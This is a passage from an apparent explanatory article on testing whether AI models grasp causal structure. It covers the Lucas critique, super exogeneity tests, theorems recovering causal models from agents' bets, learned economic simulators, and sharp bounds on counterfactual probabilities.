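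Laboratory tests of new molecules go further, because the AI model chooses the intervention. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, reports that proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to a UA.News summary of a report in Nature. A model can't recall a test result for a protein that nobody has made before, and a randomly chosen protein would very rarely bind to a given target.

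Specialised biology models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates, so GPT-6.2 was only partly responsible for the result. A successful design also doesn't show how GPT-6.2 arrived at it. It could have reached the same 11% by using something like a causal model of how shape and charge hold two molecules together, or by combining features that often appear in proteins known to bind.

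The laboratory could learn more by also making proteins that GPT-6.2 predicts will fail. For a design that works, GPT-6.2 could propose two equally small changes, one that should stop the binding and one that should not. Correct predictions about many such pairs would be hard to explain by a general resemblance to known binders, since both altered proteins would resemble those binders about equally.

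## Why do fitted relationships fail when policy changes?

A government can change a rule as well as a single variable. For example, a central bank may start to raise interest rates more sharply when inflation rises. People who understand the new rule expect a different future and change their behavior, so a relationship fitted under the old rule can fail even if nobody's preferences or abilities have changed. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who made it famous in 1976.

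### The simplest case

Suppose a firm supplies a government. Let x(t) be this month's orders above the normal level, and y(t) the number of extra workers the firm hires. The firm hires a workers for each extra order it expects next month:

y(t) = a × E[x(t+1)]

E stands for the firm's expectation, given what it knows this month. The government's purchasing policy makes orders follow

x(t+1) = r × x(t) + u(t+1)

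where r is the share of extra orders that carries over to the next month and u is unpredictable. The firm's best forecast of next month's orders is r × x(t), so it hires y(t) = a × r × x(t) workers.

An investigator who regresses hiring on current orders will therefore find a slope of a × r. If a = 2 and r = 0.9, the slope is 1.8, and the regression fits perfectly. The government then adopts short contracts, which lowers r to 0.2. After 10 extra orders, the firm now expects 2 extra orders next month instead of 9, so it hires 4 workers instead of 18. The slope has fallen to 0.4, but the firm still hires two workers per expected order. In the Cowles economists' terms, a is a structural parameter and the slope is a reduced-form coefficient.

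In an ordinary structural break, by contrast, the behaviour itself changes. If a new machine halved the labour each order needs, a would fall to 1 and the slope to 0.9 under the old purchasing policy. The slope alone doesn't show which kind of change occurred, since 0.4 could also come from r = 0.9 and a = 4/9. The investigator has to use the record of orders to estimate r separately.

A surprise doesn't change the slope if it occurs within a regime, a stable set of rules under which the data arise. If u jumps by 50 in one month and r is still 0.9, the firm hires 90 more workers, as the old regression predicts. If the government lowers r without telling anyone, the slope also stays at 1.8 for a while, and starts to change only when the firm notices that orders no longer last.

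### What Lucas argued

The large economic models of the 1970s consisted of fitted equations with fixed parameters, θ. To evaluate a policy, economists fed in a planned path for taxes or spending and calculated the result. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, objected that θ depends on λ, the parameters of the policy rule. In the hiring example, λ is r and θ(λ) is 2r. Anyone comparing two policies therefore needs to know the function θ(λ), not just its value under one past policy.

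Lucas praised these models' short-term forecasting record but argued that it had no bearing on their use for evaluating policy. When an equation's recent errors all ran in one direction, forecasters adjusted its intercept. This kept the next few forecasts accurate while the parameters drifted, but it did not show how the parameters would change under a new policy.

One of Lucas's examples was a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Suppose a machine costs 100 and loses 15% of its value each year, and the firm's cost of capital is 14%. Ignoring taxes on profits, using the machine for a year costs 114 − 85 = 29. A permanent 10% credit lowers the prices of new and used machines alike, so the cost falls by a tenth, to 26.1. If the credit will be gone next year, the firm pays 90 now but will own a used machine worth 85. The cost falls to 102.6 − 85 = 17.6, a saving about four times as large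 as under the permanent credit.

Standard estimates at the time treated every investment tax credit as permanent, although governments used them to encourage firms to invest sooner. Lucas calculated that switching on a credit that is typically absent for five years and present for one would raise the desired stock of equipment about 4.5 times as much as the standard method implied. He expected the ratio to be somewhat smaller if firms took longer than a year to adjust.

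Lucas's most consequential example was the Phillips curve, the observed tendency of unemployment to be low and output high when inflation is high. Suppose output exceeds its trend by half a percentage point for each point of *unexpected* inflation. As long as people expect 2% inflation, a year with 4% will have output 1% above trend, and the data will show a stable trade-off. A government might then aim for 4% every year. Once people expect 4%, output returns to its trend while inflation stays at 4%.

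In Lucas's version, sellers see the price of their own product but can't immediately tell whether a rise comes from higher demand for that product or from general inflation. The more erratic inflation is, the more they attribute a price rise to it and the less they increase production. A policy that makes inflation more volatile therefore steepens the Phillips curve (drawn with inflation on the vertical axis), while one that raises average inflation shifts it.

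Lucas credited Frank Knight, John Muth and Milton Friedman with his main ideas, and noted that Jacob Marschak and Jan Tinbergen, two founders of econometrics, had anticipated most of his criticisms. Muth had supplied the assumption of rational expectations, under which people's forecasts match the true probabilities given what they know.

Despite his critique, Lucas thought economists could forecast how people would respond to a stable, well-understood policy rule, because economists and the public would then be forecasting the same thing. He saw no prospect of forecasting responses to a series of unannounced decisions.

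### Rival theories that fit one regime equally well

Thomas Sargent drew a related conclusion about testing theories in *The Observational Equivalence of Natural and Unnatural Rate Theories of Macroeconomics* (1975). Under the "natural rate" theory, only unexpected changes in the money supply affect output, while under the rival theories expected changes affect it too.

A version with one past period is enough to show the problem. Let m be the money supply and y output, both measured as deviations from trend, and suppose the central bank's rule is m(t) = 0.9m(t−1) + e(t). The unexpected part of the money supply is e(t), or m(t) − 0.9m(t−1). If output responds one for one to this surprise, then

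y(t) = m(t) − 0.9m(t−1)

But a rival theorist can interpret the same equation without expectations, as a direct effect of this period's money that is partly reversed a period later. The two theories make identical forecasts, so they will fit equally well for as long as the central bank keeps its rule.

The two theories make different predictions about policy. If the central bank announces that it will hold m at 10 permanently, the natural rate theory predicts no lasting effect on output, because there are no more surprises. The rival theory predicts that output will stay 10 − 9 = 1 above trend.

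A change in the central bank's rule can separate the two theories. If the bank lowers its coefficient from 0.9 to 0.2 and people learn the new rule, the natural rate theory predicts that the output equation will become y(t) = m(t) − 0.2m(t−1). The rival theory predicts that the 0.9 in the equation will not change. If two AI models had each learned one of these theories, an evaluator could use the rule change to tell which model had learned which theory, but could not do so from any score on data from the old regime.

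Without a change of regime, economists need an extra assumption. They might assume that a variable that helps people forecast money has no direct effect on output. If that variable still helps to explain output, the result favours the natural rate theory. As with rain in the fruit market, the conclusion depends on the assumption being true.

### Super exogeneity

In 1983 Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard turned the idea of stability across regimes into a formal condition. They distinguished three kinds of exogeneity, which Ericsson, Hendry and Mizon (1998) later applied to policy analysis in *Exogeneity, Cointegration, and Economic Policy Analysis*. Suppose we want the parameters of a relation that gives y for each value of x:

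- x is *weakly exogenous* if we can estimate those parameters efficiently without modelling how x comes about.
- x is *strongly exogenous* if, in addition, y does not Granger-cause x.
- x is *super exogenous* if x is weakly exogenous and the parameters also stay the same when the process generating x changes.

Only super exogeneity justifies using the relation between y and x to predict the effects of a new policy for x. To test for it, an investigator first shows that the process generating x changed, then checks whether the relation stayed constant through the change.

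In the hiring example, the first step is to show that r fell. The second can distinguish the original firm from one that ignores the future and simply hires 1.8 workers per current order:

| | Slope when r = 0.9 | Slope when r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hires 2 workers per expected order | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Hires 1.8 workers per current order | 1.8 | 1.8 |

For the second firm, x is super exogenous and the Lucas critique doesn't apply. You can't distinguish the firms using the first column alone, so the first step is essential. A failure at the second step is also ambiguous, because something else, such as the new machine, may have changed behaviour at the same time.

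### Does the critique matter in practice?

Most economists accepted Lucas's logic, but evidence that it mattered was hard to find. In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) collected every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no empirical support for the critique. They also reported that a UK money demand relation passed tests of super exogeneity, and that many other studies had similar results.

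A test that finds no change in fitted relationships after a policy change counts against the Lucas critique only if it would have detected such a change. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, checked this for the super exogeneity test by simulating an economy in which a change of policy substantially altered the fitted relationships. The test could not reliably detect the changes in samples of realistic size.

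Rudebusch (2002; journal version 2005) objected in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* that Lindé's simulated economy did not behave much like a real one. Rudebusch instead used a model estimated from US data, with policy rules that other economists had estimated for the Federal Reserve before and after about 1980. Each simulation ran for 30 years under one rule, then 30 under another. People in the simulated economy had rational expectations and recognised the new rule immediately. Rudebusch then fitted equations that used only past data and applied a Chow test, which checks whether an equation's coefficients differ between two periods.

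The true coefficients differed in every simulation with forward-looking people. Yet the test, which gives a false alarm about 5% of the time, detected a change in a median of 6% of samples across combinations of model and rules, and in at most 15.8% for any one combination. When Rudebusch roughly doubled the effect of interest rates on output, the highest detection rate rose to 45%.

Rudebusch concluded that the critique was correct in theory but had modest effects for the policy changes that had occurred. A fitted relation can look stable because policy hardly changed or because its coefficients depend only weakly on policy, and he favoured the second explanation. The average coefficients moved little in most cases, but in one forward-looking version the estimated effect of interest rates on output averaged 0.03 under an early rule and 0.10 under a later one. The estimates were too imprecise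 for a test to detect that difference, though it might matter to a central bank choosing an interest rate. Rudebusch also warned against relying on such equations for policies outside past experience.

The usual remedy was to model people's expectations and goals explicitly, in the hope that the parameters describing them would not change with policy. *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?* (Estrella and Fuhrer 1999, final version 2003) tested this on US data from 1966 to 1997. It compared equations that used only past values with forward-looking ones derived from models of rational households and firms, and looked for breaks at known changes in Federal Reserve policy.

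The tests rejected stability for both forward-looking versions, which were expected to be stable, with p-values below 0.05 for one and below one in ten million for the other. They did not reject it for the backward-looking model, with p-values of 0.19 or more. If a model describes people's goals or expectations wrongly, its supposedly deep parameters will shift like any others.

This is good evidence against trusting a parameter just because it is structural in theory, but weaker evidence that the backward-looking model was sound. The simplest forward-looking model fitted so badly that its inflation predictions were negatively correlated with actual inflation, and its instability came entirely from shifts in the intercepts. When Estrella and Fuhrer tested for a break without fixing its date in advance, the backward-looking model failed too, with a p-value of 0.019.

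In *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models* (2006), Lubik and Surico found another reason why earlier tests might have missed the effect. The standard Chow test assumes that an equation's random errors are equally large before and after the change. But a new policy rule can alter the size of the errors as well as the coefficients, and US output and inflation became much less volatile in the early 1980s. In their simulations of that policy shift, the standard test detected the change in the inflation equation 9% of the time. A test that allowed for unequal errors detected it 45% of the time, and 78% with about twice as much data. Detection remained poor for the output equation, at 17% and 12%.

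On actual US data from 1960 to 2005, the standard test again found no break in the output or inflation equations. The corrected test found breaks in both, which Lubik and Surico dated to 1983 for output and 1981 for inflation, close to the 1980 break in the interest-rate equation. The timing fits the Lucas critique, though other changes in the economy during those years could also explain the breaks. Their simulations assumed an unusually consequential shift, from a policy too weak to pin down inflation to one that did. When they simulated a milder shift, the corrected test detected the change in the inflation equation only 23% of the time.

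These later results undermine the early conclusion that the critique had failed in practice, because many of the tests behind that conclusion would probably have missed a real effect. They don't refute Rudebusch's view that the effect of moderate policy changes is often small.

### How far the regime has to move

The hiring example shows how much the size of the change matters. Suppose the firm's hiring also varies randomly, with a standard deviation of 3 workers, while u has a standard deviation of 1. The investigator has 60 months of data from each regime and tests at the 5% level whether the slope changed:

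| Change in r | Change in slope | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 0.85 | 1.8 to 1.7 | 7% |
| 0.9 to 0.2 | 1.8 to 0.4 | 92% |

A stable relation passes the test 95% of the time. After the small change, the unstable relation passes 93% of the time, so a pass is almost no evidence of stability. After the large change, the unstable relation passes only 8% of the time, so a pass is about 12 times as likely if the relation is stable.

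The same calculation applies to Rudebusch's simulations. With the original estimates, the Chow test detected a change at most 15.8% of the time, so a pass favours stability by no more than about 1.13 to 1. Even the 45% detection rate, which required a much stronger effect of interest rates, raises this only to about 1.7 to 1. An investigator who reports that a relation survived a change of policy should therefore also report how far the policy moved and how often the test would have detected a relation that depended on the policy. The investigator can also test a forecasting rule known to depend on the old policy across the same change. If that rule survives too, the change was too small to distinguish relations that depend on the policy from those that don't.

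## What does performance in a new regime show about an AI model?

Suppose the hospital reverses its treatment rule. Doctors now treat mild patients with probability 0.8 and severe ones with probability 0.2, and nothing else changes. On average, the next 1,000 patients look like this:

| | Treated | of whom recovered | Untreated | of whom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 400 | 360 | 100 | 80 |
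| Severe | 100 | 40 | 400 | 120 |
| All | 500 | 400 | 500 | 200 |

The recovery rate has risen from 0.50 to 0.80 among treated patients and fallen from 0.70 to 0.40 among untreated patients. But the four rates for mild and severe patients, with and without treatment, are the same as before, and 65% would still recover if the hospital treated everybody. An AI model that had learned only the old overall rates would be off by 0.30 for both the treated and untreated groups. A model that had learned the four separate rates could calculate both new figures, given the new rule.

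Some rule changes would make a poor test. If the hospital had halved its original treatment rates, to 0.1 for mild patients and 0.4 for severe ones, four in five treated patients would still be severe, and the old figure of 0.50 would still be right for treated patients. The tester should also ask for predictions before supplying any records from the new regime, because an AI model that sees a few hundred of them can predict the new rates by averaging.

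Even then, a correct prediction shows only that the AI model relies on something that this change did not affect. It might still fail if the patients became sicker on average or the doctors started choosing treatments by age.

### Recovering a causal model from bets

A thermostat keeps a room at a steady temperature without any model of the room. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, imagines connecting one to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets colder, the thermostat turns up the air conditioner, which makes the room colder still. An agent that kept succeeding after many such changes would need to track what each mechanism does.

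Richens and Everitt (2024) turned this intuition into a theorem in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. Their agent makes a decision to maximise a known utility, such as its winnings from a bet. The tester changes the environment through local interventions, each of which alters a variable without reference to any other, for example by fixing or reversing its value. The tester can also mix interventions, choosing between them at random with known probabilities. The agent knows which intervention or mixture is in force. Its regret is how far its expected utility falls short of the best it could have achieved under that intervention or mixture.

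They proved three results, which hold for almost all environments in the same sense as the causal hierarchy theorem:

- If the agent has zero regret under every mixture of local interventions, its choices determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence its utility.
- If its regret is never more than δ, its choices determine an approximate causal model. For small δ, the error in the probabilities grows in proportion to δ.
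- Conversely, an accurate enough causal model is all an agent needs to achieve low regret.

The hospital shows how the recovery works. Suppose an agent wins 1 if it correctly predicts whether a patient will recover, and 0 otherwise. The tester announces that, with probability q, something will prevent the patient from recovering. Otherwise the hospital will treat the patient regardless of severity. The chance of recovery is then (1 − q) × 0.65. The agent should bet on recovery as long as this is above one half, so its bet should flip at

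q = 1 − 0.5/0.65 ≈ 0.23

A tester who doesn't know the recovery rate can raise q until the bet flips, then calculate 0.5/(1 − 0.23) ≈ 0.65. If the rate is below one half, the tester mixes in a guaranteed recovery instead of a guaranteed failure. Bets under six interventions reveal these rates:

| Intervention | Guaranteed outcome in the mixture | Bet flips at q = | Implied recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
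| Treat everybody | Failure | 0.23 | 0.65 |
| Treat nobody | Failure | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| Make the case mild and treat it | Failure | 0.44 | 0.9 |
| Make the case mild, no treatment | Failure | 0.38 | 0.8 |
| Make the case severe and treat it | Recovery | 0.17 | 0.4 |
| Make the case severe, no treatment | Recovery | 0.29 | 0.3 |

An agent that confused association with causation would be detectable in the first two rows. It would expect 50% of treated patients and 70% of untreated ones to recover under the hospital's original rule, so its bets would flip at 0 and 0.29.

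The tester can also infer the doctors' original rule from the agent's bets, although the agent never bets on who gets treated. Suppose the tester makes a case severe and leaves the treatment decision to the doctors, and the agent's flip point then implies a recovery rate of 0.38. The recovery rate for severe patients is 0.3 without treatment and 0.4 with it, so the agent must expect the doctors to treat them with probability 0.8.

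Now suppose the agent makes mistakes, but its regret is at most 0.05 per bet. A flip at 0.23 then means the recovery rate is between 0.62 and 0.68, and a flip at 0.09 means it is between 0.52 and 0.58. The ranges don't overlap, so the tester can still conclude that the treatment helps. With a regret of up to 0.2, the ranges would overlap, and the tester could no longer tell whether it helps.

Richens and Everitt tested their procedure on 1,000 random simulated environments, each with two hidden variables, one of which caused the other. They let the agent's regret reach 30% of the difference in expected utility between its two options. The procedure still found the right causal direction about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

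The theorem also implies that if the training data do not identify the causal model, no training method can guarantee low regret under all these interventions.

### The theorem's assumptions

The tester has to know what the agent is trying to achieve. Suppose an agent believes that only 50% of patients would recover if the hospital treated everybody, but values a correct bet on recovery 1.6 times as much as a correct bet on failure. Its bet also flips at 0.23, so a tester who assumed equal values would wrongly conclude that it believes the rate is 0.65. An LLM that habitually gives optimistic answers could mislead the tester in the same way. More questions may reveal the error. For example, if the agent with unequal values also believes the associational rate of 0.70 for untreated patients, its bet in the second row of the table would flip at 0.45 instead of 0.09. In general, though, Levine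 notes that a tester can't determine both an agent's goal and its causal model from behaviour alone.

The agent also has to know which intervention is in force. Richens and Everitt argue that this makes their result stronger, because an agent that can succeed without that information could also succeed with it by ignoring it. But an agent that has to discover the regime from experience may succeed in a different way.

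*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two regimes require different actions in the same situation, an agent that does well in both must have something in its memory that differs between them. Suppose the agent must bet on whether an untreated patient will recover, and doesn't know whether the hospital has reversed its rule. It should bet on recovery under the old rule, where the recovery rate is 0.70, and on failure under the new one, where it is 0.40.

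A running count of recent recoveries, which contains no causal model, would be enough for the hospital bet. A second theorem by Yamin and colleagues assumes a more capable memory, one good enough to predict the value of each action for a wide enough range of goals that test what happens next. An outsider can use such a memory to work out approximately what each action does in the current regime.

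The family of interventions is also very large because it includes every mixture of local interventions on every relevant variable. Some of these cannot be carried out. For example, a hospital cannot make randomly chosen patients severely ill. A tester can describe such a case to an LLM and ask it for a bet, but that tests how the LLM reasons about a description rather than how it behaves in a hospital.

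Finally, the agent's decision must not change the environment, so the result covers an agent that bets on a patient but not one that decides how to treat the patient. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extended the result to agents whose actions affect their environment, such as a robot that moves objects around a factory.

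*Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) works through an example in which an agent tries to match a variable Y that depends on another variable, X. The agent's decision normally affects X, but the tester fixes X at 0 with probability q and otherwise sets Y to 1. The agent's best choice changes at q = 5/7, which shows that Y is 0 with probability 0.7 when X is 0.

The algorithm in the shorter version requires an agent that always acts optimally, and it does not infer the probabilities for variables that the decision directly affects. If the agent were the hospital's doctor, the patient's recovery would be one of those variables, so the algorithm could infer other parts of the causal model without finding the effect of the treatment.

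### What a finite test can claim

Estimating a single recovery rate takes few questions if the agent is consistent. A tester who repeatedly halves the range that contains the flip can locate it to within 0.001 in ten bets. Drawing 100 values of q at random, as Richens and Everitt do, would give the implied recovery rate a standard error of about 0.04. An LLM that sometimes changes its answer to the same question would require more questions. Levine lists as an open problem how many experiments it takes to recover the whole causal model to a given accuracy when the agent's choices are partly random.

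The theorem requires a limit on the agent's regret under *every* intervention, which is harder to establish. Random checks, like those on the digit-reading networks, can show that serious errors are rare, but the rare errors might occur on the only interventions that would expose a missing arrow.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) replaces the worst case with an average over a chosen set of diagnostic goals, which is easier to estimate from a sample. An agent with low average regret on those goals must approximately encode the effects of its own actions, even if it acts partly at random. The result does not extend to counterfactuals without further assumptions.

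A finite test therefore supports a claim about the kinds of intervention it sampled. The tester can strengthen the claim by building a causal model from some of the answers and checking whether that model predicts the rest. If it does, an outsider can recover a causal model from the AI model's choices, which is the middle of the three readings of "grasps". Levine points out that the theorem does not establish how, or even whether, the agent represents the causal model internally.

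### New goals in a familiar environment

A tester can also keep the environment the same and change what the agent has to achieve. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that receives a goal made up of as many as n steps. The agent can see the full state of its environment, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They prove that its choices determine how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. If the true probability is P, the error is at most

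√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The proof gives the agent a choice between two goals, and its first action shows which one it considers easier. For example, suppose a machine starts on 70% of attempts. The agent can aim for at most k successful starts in 100 attempts, or for more than k. It should aim for more than k when k is well below 70, and for at most k when k is well above 70, so the value of k at which it switches shows the machine's reliability.

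With δ = 0.1 and a true probability of 0.5, the error is at most 0.11 for goals with 51 steps and 0.03 for goals with 501. If the true probability is 0.001, the error for 51 steps is at most about 0.007, which is seven times the probability itself. An agent can therefore be very competent and still know little about rare events. Agents that pursue only immediate results need not know any of these probabilities, and Richens and colleagues show that such an agent can be optimal even if the probabilities cannot be inferred from its choices.

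The proof assumes that the agent is reasonably competent at every goal in the set, but the method worked in a simulation where every trained agent failed completely at some goals. The environment had 20 states and 5 actions. The average error in the recovered probabilities still fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals, at about the rate the theorem would suggest.

*World Models in Pieces* (2026) explains that if an agent is not competent at a set of goals, a different model of the environment can fit its behaviour on those goals equally well. The paper therefore certifies only the parts of the environment where the agent has to be nearly optimal, such as a bottleneck it must pass through.

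Success with new goals is weaker evidence of causal knowledge than success in new regimes. In a control room with two gauges, one of which drives the other, an agent that knows how its own actions move both gauges can plan perfectly without knowing which gauge is the cause. It needs that knowledge only if someone disconnects a gauge or sets it by hand. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with changed goals.

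### Learned simulators of an economy

*DSGE as a Structured World Model* (Xu, 2026) used simulated economies because few real systems allow a tester to impose hundreds of interventions. Economists tried to answer the Lucas critique with dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which derive an economy's behaviour from the goals and expectations of households and firms. Xu's benchmark, DSGE-Gym, contains eight of these models, with 11 to 230 variables each. AI models learn to simulate an economy by predicting its next state from its current state and the coming shocks.

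The AI models ranged from a linear regression to transformers. They were accurate when tested under the policy they were trained on with ordinary shocks, with errors of about 0.004 to 0.08 in standardised units. When the shocks were five times their usual size, errors were up to about 40 times larger. In the simplest economy, the transformer's error reached 3.8.

These failures are weak evidence about causal understanding. In the 230-variable economy, the true relation between one period and the next was linear, yet the transformer's error under extreme shocks was 3.5, about ten times that of the linear regression. The regression did better because it correctly assumed a linear relation, and it had no more information than the transformer about what caused what. Extreme shocks mainly test whether a model extrapolates correctly beyond the data it was fitted to.

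The policy changes are closer to the hospital's new rule. Xu compared AI models trained under the original policy alone with others trained on the same amount of data from a wide range of shocks and policies. The table gives their errors under a new policy:

| New policy | Linear, original policy only | Linear, many policies | Transformer, original policy only | Transformer, many policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
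| Higher, more persistent government spending | 0.69 | 0.02 | 2.91 | 0.30 |
| More generous unemployment benefits | 5.68 | 0.02 | 4.23 | 0.15 |
| Lower cost of starting a firm | 18.88 | 0.03 | 15.11 | 0.30 |
| Central bank reacts more strongly to inflation | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Central banks also respond to the exchange rate | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

In the first three rows, the new policy moves the economy into states that were rare or absent under the old one. According to the paper's abstract, the wider training reduced errors in such cases by a factor of 10 to 280. Including the firm-entry economy raises the largest reduction to a factor of about 670. The linear regression improved the most, while the transformer's error fell by a factor of about 10 to 50.

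The last two policies keep the economy within a narrower range of states than before. AI models trained only on the original policy already did fairly well under them, so a good score is weak evidence that an AI model understands the policy, just as passing a super exogeneity test is weak evidence when the policy change is small.

The wider training also made the transformers and similar networks less accurate under ordinary conditions. It reduced the transformer's error under extreme shocks in most of the economies, but raised it from 4.4 to 6.5 in one with a carbon tax.

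### Structure or coverage?

Xu attributes the improvement to economic structure, arguing that only a structural model can generate data from policies nobody has tried. This is a reasonable claim about the simulator, but it does not show that the AI models trained on the simulator's data learned the structure.

The training policies covered a range that included the test policies, so an AI model could succeed by interpolating between similar cases. The same simulator produced the training data and the correct answers. If it misrepresents how households respond to a new policy, an AI model trained on it will learn the mistake and still get a high score. Xu acknowledges both problems and describes the results as a measure of what the simulator's data make possible, not of how well an AI model generalises to policies absent from its training data.

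Other results in the paper also support the coverage explanation. A linear regression has no representation of households' goals or expectations, yet it gained the most from the wider data. Xu also tried supplying structure more directly, which didn't help. A linear approximation of the simplest economy's true solution had an error of about 0.80 under extreme shocks, compared with about 0.37 for a small neural network trained on ordinary data. Penalising the network for violating some of the economy's equilibrium conditions didn't improve it either. These were crude ways of adding structure, so a better one might still help.

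Xu proposes but has not run two experiments that would help distinguish between the explanations. One would test AI models on a band of policies left out of their training data. The other would train AI models on equally varied data generated without an economic model, for example by randomly perturbing the parameters of a fitted forecasting equation. If those AI models did just as well, the economic structure would not be responsible for the improvement.

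*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compared AI models trained on matched data with and without the correct causal graph, in simulated environments with several agents. When the models could observe everything, the graph made no direct difference to their errors in unfamiliar conditions. It helped when part of the environment was hidden and when the layout changed. Knowing the causal structure may therefore matter most when observations are incomplete, which a test with complete information would not reveal.

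A stronger regime test would change a part of the system that never varied in training. Suppose an AI model learns from hospitals with many different treatment rules but always an even mix of mild and severe patients. It could learn how the recovery rate among treated patients varies with the rule without learning separate rates for mild and severe cases. The tester then restores the original rule but tells the model that 80% of patients are now mild. Equal numbers of mild and severe patients would receive the treatment, and 65% of those treated would recover. A model that had learned only the link between rules and recovery rates would still predict 50%.

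## What does a counterfactual test add?

A counterfactual test checks whether an AI model can determine how a past case would have turned out if one thing had been different. To do so, the model has to infer what was particular to that case. A test in a new regime instead covers patients the hospital has yet to treat.

Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, give a simple example. Ravi orders 6 catering trays at $68 each, with a 14% discount on the food. There is also a service fee for each tray, which the question does not state. The bill comes to $353.88. What would 11 trays have cost? The calculation has three steps:

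1. Infer the background conditions from what happened. The food cost 6 × $68 × 0.86 = $350.88, which leaves $3 in fees, or $0.50 per tray.
2. Change the antecedent, the "if" part of the question. The order is now for 11 trays, and the fee per tray stays at $0.50.
3. Recompute. The bill would have been 11 × $68 × 0.86 + 11 × $0.50 = $648.78.

Researchers call these steps abduction, action and prediction. For a hospital patient, abduction would estimate the U terms in the structural causal model, such as the patient's general health. Action would replace the treatment equation, and prediction would solve the equations again with the same U terms.

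An interventional question needs only the last two steps. If Ravi's question had stated the fee, anyone could have priced 11 trays without looking at the first bill. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls a simulated alternative that skips the first step "only conditional generation with causal language attached".

### Why a perfect trial leaves a range

We can work out the fee from Ravi's bill because we know the pricing rule and only one fee fits. We can infer much less from a patient's recovery. Suppose the hospital runs its coin-flip trial on so many patients that sampling error disappears, and finds that 65% recover with treatment and 55% without. We still can't determine from these rates what share of patients would recover only if treated.

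Every patient belongs to one of four groups. Let a be the share who recover either way, b the share who recover only if treated, c the share who recover only if untreated, and d the share who never recover. The trial gives two equations, and the shares must add up to one:

- a + b = 0.65
- a + c = 0.55
- a + b + c + d = 1

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives b = 0.10 + c. Since c can't be negative, b is at least 0.10. Subtracting the second from the third gives b = 0.45 − d, so b is at most 0.45. Both limits are possible:

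| Group | Share at the lower limit | Share at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recover either way | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Recover only if treated | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Recover only if untreated | 0 | 0.35 |
| Never recover | 0.35 | 0 |

In the first case the treatment harms nobody, and in the second it harms more than a third of patients. The trial would look the same in both, however many patients it included. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the general formula. If p₁ is the recovery rate with treatment and p₀ the rate without it, then

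max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ b ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

These bounds are sharp, meaning that no further narrowing is possible without more data or assumptions.

Knowing each patient's severity helps. Kuroki and Cai (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, calculate the bounds within each group of patients and then average them:

| Patients | Recover if treated | Recover if untreated | Lowest b | Highest b |
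|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Severe | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| All | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The limit for mild patients is 0.20 because only 20% of them fail to recover without treatment. For severe patients, the limit is 0.40 because only 40% recover with treatment.

Even without severity, the hospital's ordinary records would narrow the range a little. The group that recovers only if treated can't include treated patients who did not recover or untreated patients who did. That leaves the 25% of patients who were treated and recovered and the 15% who were untreated and did not recover, so b is at most 0.40.

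To get a single number, we could assume that the treatment never harms anyone. Then c = 0 and b is exactly 0.10. We can test this assumption because it implies that the recovery rate under the doctors' own rule lies between the rates for treating nobody and treating everybody, which it does, at 0.60. But the same data, including severity, also fit a treatment that harms 20% of patients, so passing this test is weak support for the assumption.

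The range is even wider for some individual cases. For a severe patient who received the treatment and recovered, the chance that the treatment caused her recovery could be anywhere from 1/4 to 1. Tian and Pearl note that courts face a similar problem when deciding whether an exposure caused someone's disease. Courts have often required that the exposure more than double the risk. If there is no confounding, meeting that standard guarantees a probability above one half that the person would have stayed healthy without the exposure. A smaller increase doesn't show that the probability is below one half, because the formula gives only a lower limit.

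### Counterfactuals that experiments can settle

Some counterfactual questions do have a single answer. One is what share of the patients whom the doctors left untreated would have recovered with treatment. If everybody were treated, the overall recovery rate would be 0.65. Patients whom the doctors treated and who recovered contribute 0.25 of this, so the untreated half must contribute the other 0.40. Their recovery rate with treatment would therefore have been 0.40/0.50 = 0.80.

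*What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2012) gives a general procedure for determining whether a counterfactual question can be answered from a causal graph and experimental results. The procedure either expresses the answer in terms of those results or reports failure. Shpitser and Pearl proved that when it fails, no other method could get the answer from the graph and experiments alone.

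Physical experiments can sometimes test more than they first appear to. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) considers experiments that change the information a later mechanism receives about X without changing X itself. For example, an experimenter can't change a job applicant's age but can change the age a recruiter sees. Even these experiments don't let anyone observe the same patient both with and without treatment. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) therefore classes the "no harm" condition as an assumption, and ordinary trials as experiments a researcher could pay for.

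A tester can thus mark a counterfactual answer right or wrong in two main ways. The tester can use a world whose mechanisms are known, such as a computer program that can run again with the same hidden values, or accept a range as the correct answer when the data don't determine a single value. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (Shu and Li, 2026) proves a single formula for the sharp bounds when treatments and outcomes have more than two values, so using ranges isn't limited to yes-or-no cases.

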